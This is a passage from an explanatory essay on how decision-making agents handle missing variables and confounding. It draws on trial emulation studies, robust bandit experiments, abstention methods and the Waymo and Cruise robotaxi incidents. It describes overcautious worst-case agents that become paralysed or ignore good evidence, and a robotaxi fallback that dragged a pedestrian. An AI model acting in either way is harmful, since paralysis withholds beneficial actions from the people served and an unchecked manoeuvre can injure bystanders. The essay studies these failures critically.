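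In the new analysis, women who started hormones had 1.42 times the risk of those who did not in the first two years, and 0.96 times the risk over the whole follow-up. The ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest. Each estimate is compatible with no effect, but together they are similar to the trial's results. Hernán and colleagues conclude that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining disagreement.

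Confounding still played some part. Prentice, Langer and colleagues, in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, compared the Women's Health Initiative trial with observational data. The heart disease results came close together only after they accounted for both confounding and time since starting hormones, and some difference remained for stroke.

The cause of the error matters when an agent sets its allowance. An info-gap tolerance covers error from every source, so a factor of 1.95 would be a relevant precedent for it. But Λ and the E-value concern only hidden confounding, so setting them from this case would make the agent too cautious about confounders. A larger Λ would also only mask the main error, which the agent could remove by comparing women from the day they start treatment.

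One famous failure isn't enough to tell how often such failures happen. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss report the RCT-DUPLICATE project's attempt to imitate 32 drug trials using insurance claims. The correlation between the trials' results and those of the imitations was 0.82 across all 32, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely with this data, although the team defined this group after seeing the results.

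*Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 of the pairs. The gaps between trials and imitations were spread about 1.9 times as widely as chance alone would produce, so a range allowing only for chance and meant to contain 95% of the gaps would contain about 70%.

Three differences in design accounted for nearly all of the excess. Some treatments began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record them. Some trials made patients stop an existing medicine at the start, which rarely happens in ordinary care. Some drugs work slowly, and patients outside trials often stop taking them early. When the model included these differences, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.003, which leaves little for hidden confounding to explain. However, Heyard and colleagues chose these three from 1,024 combinations of ten characteristics,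 using only 29 pairs, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found weaker agreement in a broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, which covered 106 pairs of imitations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest imitations. The imitations were almost unbiased on average, with effects 0.97 times those in the trials, but an agent making one decision also needs to know how far off a single estimate may be. In 88 of the 106 pairs, the two results were within a factor of 1.43 of each other. The hospital's analysis overstates the true risk ratio by a factor of 1.65, so it would be among the 18 pairs that differed by more.

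These comparisons probably make observational research look more accurate than it is, because all the teams worked after the trial results were published, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues, which covered 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, with a discrepancy of 1.31 in the results for mortality. Sixteen comparisons are few, but they are closer to the situation of an agent deciding whether to adopt a new policy, which has no trial result to aim for.

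### How accurate scientists' error bars have been

Physicists can repeat their experiments and measure quantities that do not change, yet they too have underestimated their errors. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements of physical constants with later, more accurate values, which fell outside the reported margins of error more often than they should have. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4, as the speed of light. The modern value is about 299,792, so the error was four times the stated margin.

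A margin of error includes only the sources of error that somebody thought to estimate, so it has the same gap as a causal model with a missing variable. An agent could correct for this by multiplying its margins by a factor based on past performance. If errors are usually twice as large as stated, an interval labelled 95% contains the truth about 67% of the time, and doubling its width raises that to 95%.

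The factor is only as reliable as the record it is based on. Hripcsak, Madigan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Honest Evidence from Observational Studies*, collected 29,982 estimated effects from 11,758 papers and found that 85% had a p-value below 0.05. Researchers are evidently more likely to publish striking results, so an agent that used published papers to learn how effects and errors behave would be learning from a selected sample.

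### What carries over to a new setting

An agent can use its past forecast errors to bound the likely size of the next one, provided the new decision is no more likely than any earlier one to have the largest error. With 50 earlier decisions, the chance that the new error will exceed all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 51, or about 2%, whatever the distribution of errors. The condition on the new decision is a form of the assumption behind empirical calibration. It is plausible for the next drug in a long series of similar comparisons, but less so for an action unlike anything in the record.

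The way an agent chooses can violate the condition even in a familiar setting. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the agent's forecasts for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent picks the plan with the highest forecast, which on average is about 0.08 too high. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to about 0.16. An allowance based on past errors in plans that people chose for other reasons would therefore be too small for an agent that searches widely, and the shortfall would grow with the number of plans the agent can consider.

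Acting can also create errors that don't appear in any earlier data. If treating everyone breeds a resistant strain, 50 negative controls from the years when half the patients received the treatment won't reveal it. An outcome missing from the model is even harder to detect, because the agent has no forecast of it to compare with what happened. So benchmarks, negative controls and comparisons with trials mostly provide evidence about confounding and study design in the outcomes that people already measure.

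### Whether data should set the allowance

Schuemie and colleagues argue that calibrating for the error researchers can measure, even imperfectly, is always better than ignoring systematic error. An analyst who won't assign probabilities to possible futures still has to decide how wide a range of futures to consider, and that choice can reverse the advice. An allowance based on past errors can at least be checked.

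People who see deep uncertainty in such decisions object that the parties disagree about which past cases are comparable, so basing a figure on one set of cases assumes an answer to that dispute. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation*, Fang, Mishra-Kalyani and colleagues (2025), a working group that includes statisticians from the US Food and Drug Administration, take a middle position. They accept outside data as a benchmark only if the data suit the question, and they say that choosing a threshold for a method such as the E-value takes expert judgement.

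The objection is strongest against using past errors as an upper limit. Using them as a lower limit requires much less agreement. The hospital needs to know only whether errors large enough to reverse its decision are common in cases at least as favourable as its own, not the exact distribution of errors. If its estimated risk ratio of 1.4 were too high by a factor of 1.4, the true ratio would be 1, meaning no effect. In Wang and colleagues' review, about one pair in six differed by slightly more than that factor, in one direction or the other. Those studies had adjusted for many differences between patients, while the hospital's agent adjusted for none. Chance accounts for some of those gaps, but the hospital still has good reason not to rely on its estimate.

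A record of small errors justifies a small allowance only for similar cases. If none of 106 earlier comparisons had been off by a factor of 1.4, that would justify a small allowance for the next comparison of the same kind, but not for a policy that changes how the illness spreads. The allowance for such a policy has to come from judgement about mechanisms that no data set has yet recorded.

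## What caution costs and whether there is a safe default

An agent that makes a large enough allowance for what its model lacks will reject every new policy, whether harmful or helpful. How much is lost depends on what the agent does instead, and a fallback that looks safe can do serious harm.

### When caution becomes paralysis

An agent is *paralysed* if its safety test rejects every option, or if no evidence it could collect while following its default would lead it to do anything else.

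If the hospital's board requires a recovery rate of at least 0.61 in every future it tests, then treating everyone, treating no one and current practice all fail, and the rule leaves no option to choose. If the agent departs from current practice only when its records guarantee an improvement, it will never depart, because observational records alone cannot guarantee one and current practice produces only more observational records.

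An agent that chooses the default once, or repeatedly because the evidence supports it, is not paralyzed. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for instance, started cautiously in the hospital but would probably have changed its policy once it could tell from the first year's results which model was right.

Patients also keep arriving when a test rejects everything, and the staff will probably go on treating them as before. In both cases the default determines what happens, so designers need to know how good it is.

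### A game with a hidden trap

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures what an agent gains and loses by planning for the worst. The agent plays a game with two arms, like those of a slot machine. One arm yields 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, the 0.7 arm also occasionally yields −1000.

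The regret figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. The trapped arm's expected reward is then 0.7 − 0.01 × 1000 = −9.3 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other arm.

The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The greedy version always pulled the arm with the highest expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead judged each arm by how it would do in the worse of the two kinds of world. It still used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward.

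| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Regret here is the expected shortfall from the best policy for the actual world, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 whether or not a catastrophe follows. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull of that arm, which is hard to avoid when the arms look identical at the start. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically pulled the trapped arm more than 60 times.

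That agent usually stopped only after a catastrophe. A hundred pulls with a 1% risk each have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, close to the 65% in the table. The agent could learn from its mistake because the game continued afterwards, but it could not have done so if the catastrophe were irreversible. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a model at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and acts on it. This barely helped, with a median regret of 595.2 under the wrong prior.

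In the mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent earned 0.4 less than it could have on 99 of its 100 pulls. Once it had worked out which arm gave the higher reward, it avoided that arm, because in a risky world the better arm is the trapped one. It earned about 30 out of a possible 70, and by avoiding the better arm, it collected no evidence that the arm was safe.

The paper's title therefore describes only part of the results. The worst-case agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with the right prior, and much worse in safe worlds. The wrong prior was also extreme. The better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10q, where q is the probability that the world is risky, so its value falls below 0.3 when q exceeds 0.04. A greedy Bayesian agent that put the risk at 10% instead of 99% would also have been badly wrong but would still have avoided the trap.

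Every agent in this experiment also had the trap among its hypotheses, so the experiment tested what happens when an agent misjudges the probability of a danger it already considers possible. A worst-case agent whose designers had never thought of trapped arms would have pulled the arm with the higher reward, like any other agent.

### An agent that ignores good news

In a companion test, Aryal and colleagues told the agent only that the first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly a hostile one, picks new probabilities within these ranges before every pull.

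The worst-case agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4 instead of 0.3. It does so even if the first arm would pay more every time. Aryal and colleagues designed it this way because a hostile mechanism could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payout as soon as the agent switched.

If the probabilities stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, this policy would lose 0.3 per pull forever. An agent that always pulled the first arm could lose up to 0.5 per pull, so the cautious choice has the smaller worst-case regret. But a Bayesian agent that considered all values in the ranges equally likely would also choose the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. They compared the worst-case agent only with agents that were each certain of one extreme combination.

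Refusing to learn is sensible if an opponent controls the payouts. But illness does not normally respond to a hospital's beliefs about it, so a hospital would not have this reason to ignore good results.

### What caution costs the hospital

The naive agent treats everyone and gets a recovery rate of 0.55. The cautious choice, keeping current practice, gives 0.60. A better-informed agent would treat no one, which gives the best rate, 0.65. For every 1,000 patients, caution therefore leads to 50 more recoveries than the naive agent's choice and 50 fewer than the best action.

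In a hospital with the same records but no confounding, treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.70, so keeping current practice would mean 100 fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients. Suppose confounding is either absent or at full strength. Unless the probability of full strength is exactly two-thirds, either treating everyone or treating no one has a higher expected recovery rate than current practice. A hospital that keeps current practice therefore gives up some expected recoveries for a predictable result. This could be worthwhile if a fall in the recovery rate would do harm beyond the patients themselves, for instance by closing the ward.

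### Current practice as the default

Unlike any new policy, current practice has a measured result, but that result holds only while the patients, the illness and the clinicians stay the same. If severe cases rose from 50% to 80% of patients, the recovery rate would fall from 0.60 to about 0.47, even if clinicians made decisions as before.

The measured result also covers only the outcomes the hospital records, so keeping current practice would continue any harm nobody has tested for, such as kidney damage.

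A default can also disappear. Clinicians achieve 0.60 by judging patients at the bedside. If an agent took over their decisions for several years and they lost that skill or left, the hospital could not return to the old practice when the agent failed. An agent that relies on current practice as a fallback needs to keep that practice in use somewhere.

### Asking someone who knows more

Cohen and Hutter's agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor it consults, provided the mentor is always available and does not cause a disaster itself. Driverless taxis show what can happen when many agents need help at once.

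On December 20, 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

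Some of the delays affected emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company told California's regulator of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. At a city hearing summarized by the local transportation authority, SFCTA, officials and Waymo agreed that moving disabled cars depended too heavily on first responders.

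Asking for help works well when agents run into difficulty at different times. But copies of the same model are missing the same variables, so their requests come together. Suppose a company runs 300 self-driving cars on one model, and each car asks one question an hour that takes a minute to answer. Five operators can handle this. If a blackout makes every car ask ten questions an hour, the company needs 50.

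Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded by giving the cars the variable they had lacked, information about regional power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively.

### Abstaining when the records are unclear

An agent can also decide only the cases where its evidence is clear. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, develop a method whose policies give each patient one of three answers: treat, do not treat, or abstain. They score an abstention as

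(expected outcome if treated + expected outcome if untreated) / 2 + p

This is the value of a coin toss plus a small bonus, p.

The algorithm splits the records in half. It uses one half to find the policy that appears best and all the others that do nearly as well. For each of these others, it builds a new policy that follows the apparent best where the two agree and abstains where they disagree. It then uses the other half to choose the best of these new policies.

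Let n be the number of records, d the complexity of the set of allowed policies, and κ the smallest chance that any kind of patient had of receiving either option. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy that never abstains by at most

constant × [d × log(n/d) + log(1/δ)] / (p × n × κ²)

The agent needs roughly ten times as many records to cut this limit to a tenth. Methods that must always choose generally need about 100 times as many. The improvement depends partly on the scoring, because the agent receives a bonus for abstaining. If the agent replaces each abstention with a coin toss and receives no bonus, the guarantee returns to the slower rate but is no worse than the usual guarantee.

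The bonus can account for the possibility that conditions have changed since the hospital collected its records. Suppose the forecasts for the two treatments could be too high by a combined total of α. If the agent chooses one treatment, that treatment's forecast could be too high by the full α, but if the agent tosses a coin, the expected error is at most α/2. Sawarni and colleagues prove that planning for this worst case is equivalent to setting the bonus at α/2.

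The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's confounding. Treating everyone has a worst case of 0.70 − α, and tossing a coin has a worst case of 0.60 − α/2, so the coin is better once α exceeds 0.20. The two forecasts are off by 0.15 each, or 0.30 in total, so an agent with an accurate α would abstain, but it would have to get α from somewhere other than its records.

To improve a policy safely, Sawarni and colleagues replace each abstention with the baseline policy's decision. They then test the resulting policy on held-out records and adopt it only if the lower confidence limit on the improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method adopted a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more records, it also found improvements more often than the alternatives. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than testing the policy that looked best.

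These guarantees assume there is no hidden confounder. Abstention protects an agent that has too few records, but not one whose records are systematically biased by a confounder. In the hospital example, treated patients recover so much more often that every policy close to the apparent best would treat everyone, so the agent would see no disagreement among them and no reason to abstain. With 500 records held back for the test, the estimated gain over current practice would be 0.10, about 2.9 standard errors above zero, and the harmful policy would usually pass.

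### A fallback manoeuvre that caused the harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) released a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The technical analysis reconstructs the car's behaviour to fractions of a second.

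The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The software had chosen this second movement as a safety measure. The car was supposed to stop and stay where it was after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others, depending partly on where the impact had occurred. The software worked out the location of the impact from its record of nearby objects just before the collision. The pedestrian was so low and so close that the car's laser sensors could detect only one raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over.

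A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map showed the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software kept searching for a better place.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

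The software could represent pedestrians, but it was missing this particular person's position. This had the same effect as a missing variable. Pulling over was reasonable given the model, but the model did not include the person the maneuver would harm. The U.S. Attorney's Office likewise says in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the car tried to pull over because its detection system had not detected anyone underneath it.

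In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) criticizes the industry's term for the state such manoeuvres aim to reach, a "minimal risk condition". Despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be small. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. Remote staff connected to the robotaxi within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. Koopman thinks a brief wait for their help would have been justified.

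A rough calculation supports this. Suppose dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. There is no basis for assuming the chance is that low when the car has just hit an object presumed to be a person and then lost track of that person.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That figure helps estimate how often the fault would cause harm across a fleet, but once the car had hit someone, its next move should have depended on the chance that the person was trapped. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025) that counts only five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians in the data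 it examined. Even one dragging among so few collisions makes that chance much higher than the per-mile figure suggests.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that, with its update, the car would have remained stationary. Staying put can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, and it can obstruct emergency vehicles, as it did during San Francisco's blackout. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly.

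Still, staying put requires less information than pulling over. It is safe if the car's current position is tolerable for a while, whereas pulling over also requires information about what is in front of, beside and beneath the car. After a collision, the model has just failed to predict something important, so a fallback that depends on less of the model is less likely to fail for the same reason.

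### Small trials and reversible steps

A small trial lets an agent learn without committing everyone to a new policy. In the hospital, assigning treatment by coin toss would not reduce the number of recoveries on average.

The random assignment is essential. Suppose the hospital instead let clinicians choose the pilot's 100 treated patients the way they choose whom to treat now. About 80 would have the mild form, and about 70 would recover, as the naive agent predicted. The pilot would appear to confirm the forecast because it reproduced the confounding.

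Even a properly randomized trial can miss rare harms. In the game with the trapped arm, 100 pulls would produce no catastrophe 37% of the time, and otherwise the agent would learn of the danger only by suffering it. If none of 100 patients in a trial has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be about 3%. Giving the treatment to 10,000 people could then harm about 300.

Some harms, such as a resistant infection, may appear only when many people are treated, and others only after the trial has ended. A small trial is therefore a good default when its harms are reversible, appear quickly and grow in proportion to the number of people treated. The agent has to use the same incomplete model to judge, before the trial starts, whether those conditions hold.

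### Paying to measure the missing variable

The hospital could also start recording severity. This would take some of the clinicians' time but would not change anyone's treatment.

Suppose the staff think no confounding and full-strength confounding are equally likely. The last row of the table shows what the hospital could achieve if it learned which was true before choosing.

| Policy | No confounding | Full-strength confounding | Average |
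|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| Current practice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Treat no one | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Find out, then choose | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.675 |

Measuring severity would raise expected recoveries per patient by 0.675 − 0.625 = 0.05 at a hospital that would otherwise treat everyone, and by 0.075 at one that would otherwise keep current practice. The cautious hospital gains more because fewer of its patients would be expected to recover without the measurement.

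One year of records would probably be enough. With 1,000 patients, comparing treated and untreated patients within each severity group would give an estimated effect of about −0.10, with a standard error of about 0.03. Without confounding, the estimate would be about +0.20, so the hospital would be very unlikely to confuse the two situations.

Waiting has a cost, since the hospital keeps current practice for that year. With 1,000 patients a year for five years, the expected totals are:

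- treat everyone from the start: 5 × 625 = 3,125 recoveries
- keep current practice throughout: 5 × 600 = 3,000
- record severity for a year, then choose: 600 + 4 × 675 = 3,300

Recording severity is the best of these plans if the hospital will use the resulting policy for long enough. It takes 18 months in total to break even with treating everyone immediately. Over five years, 1,000 bedside assessments would yield 175 more recoveries, so the assessments are worthwhile if a recovery is worth more than about six of them.

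Severity data could be even more valuable if the treatment helped one group and harmed the other. If it raised the recovery rate by 0.10 in mild cases and lowered it in severe ones, the hospital could treat only the mild cases and gain 0.05 recoveries per patient over treating no one, which is more than it would gain by treating everyone.

Agents can undervalue such information for opposite reasons. An agent that is certain of its model expects to learn nothing from a measurement, like the tribe that never skips its dawn ritual. A strict maximin agent may decline to measure because it considers only the worst case. If confounding were at two-thirds of full strength, treating everyone and treating no one would both give a recovery rate of 0.60, so knowing the strength would not help the agent choose. A maximin agent that considers every strength from zero to full must allow for this case.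 It therefore sees no guaranteed gain from recording severity, and would decline to record it if doing so had even a small drawback.

Judging options by regret avoids this problem in the hospital. Keeping current practice could fall short of the best policy by 0.10 every year, while recording severity limits nearly all of that shortfall to the first year. An agent that counts missed improvements as losses can be cautious about harm and still choose to gather information.

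The staff can do this calculation only because they already suspect that severity influences both treatment and recovery. If another hidden factor also influenced both, adjusting for severity might leave a large bias. A randomized trial would avoid that bias and, in this example, give about the same precision with the same number of patients, but it would change the treatment some of them receive.
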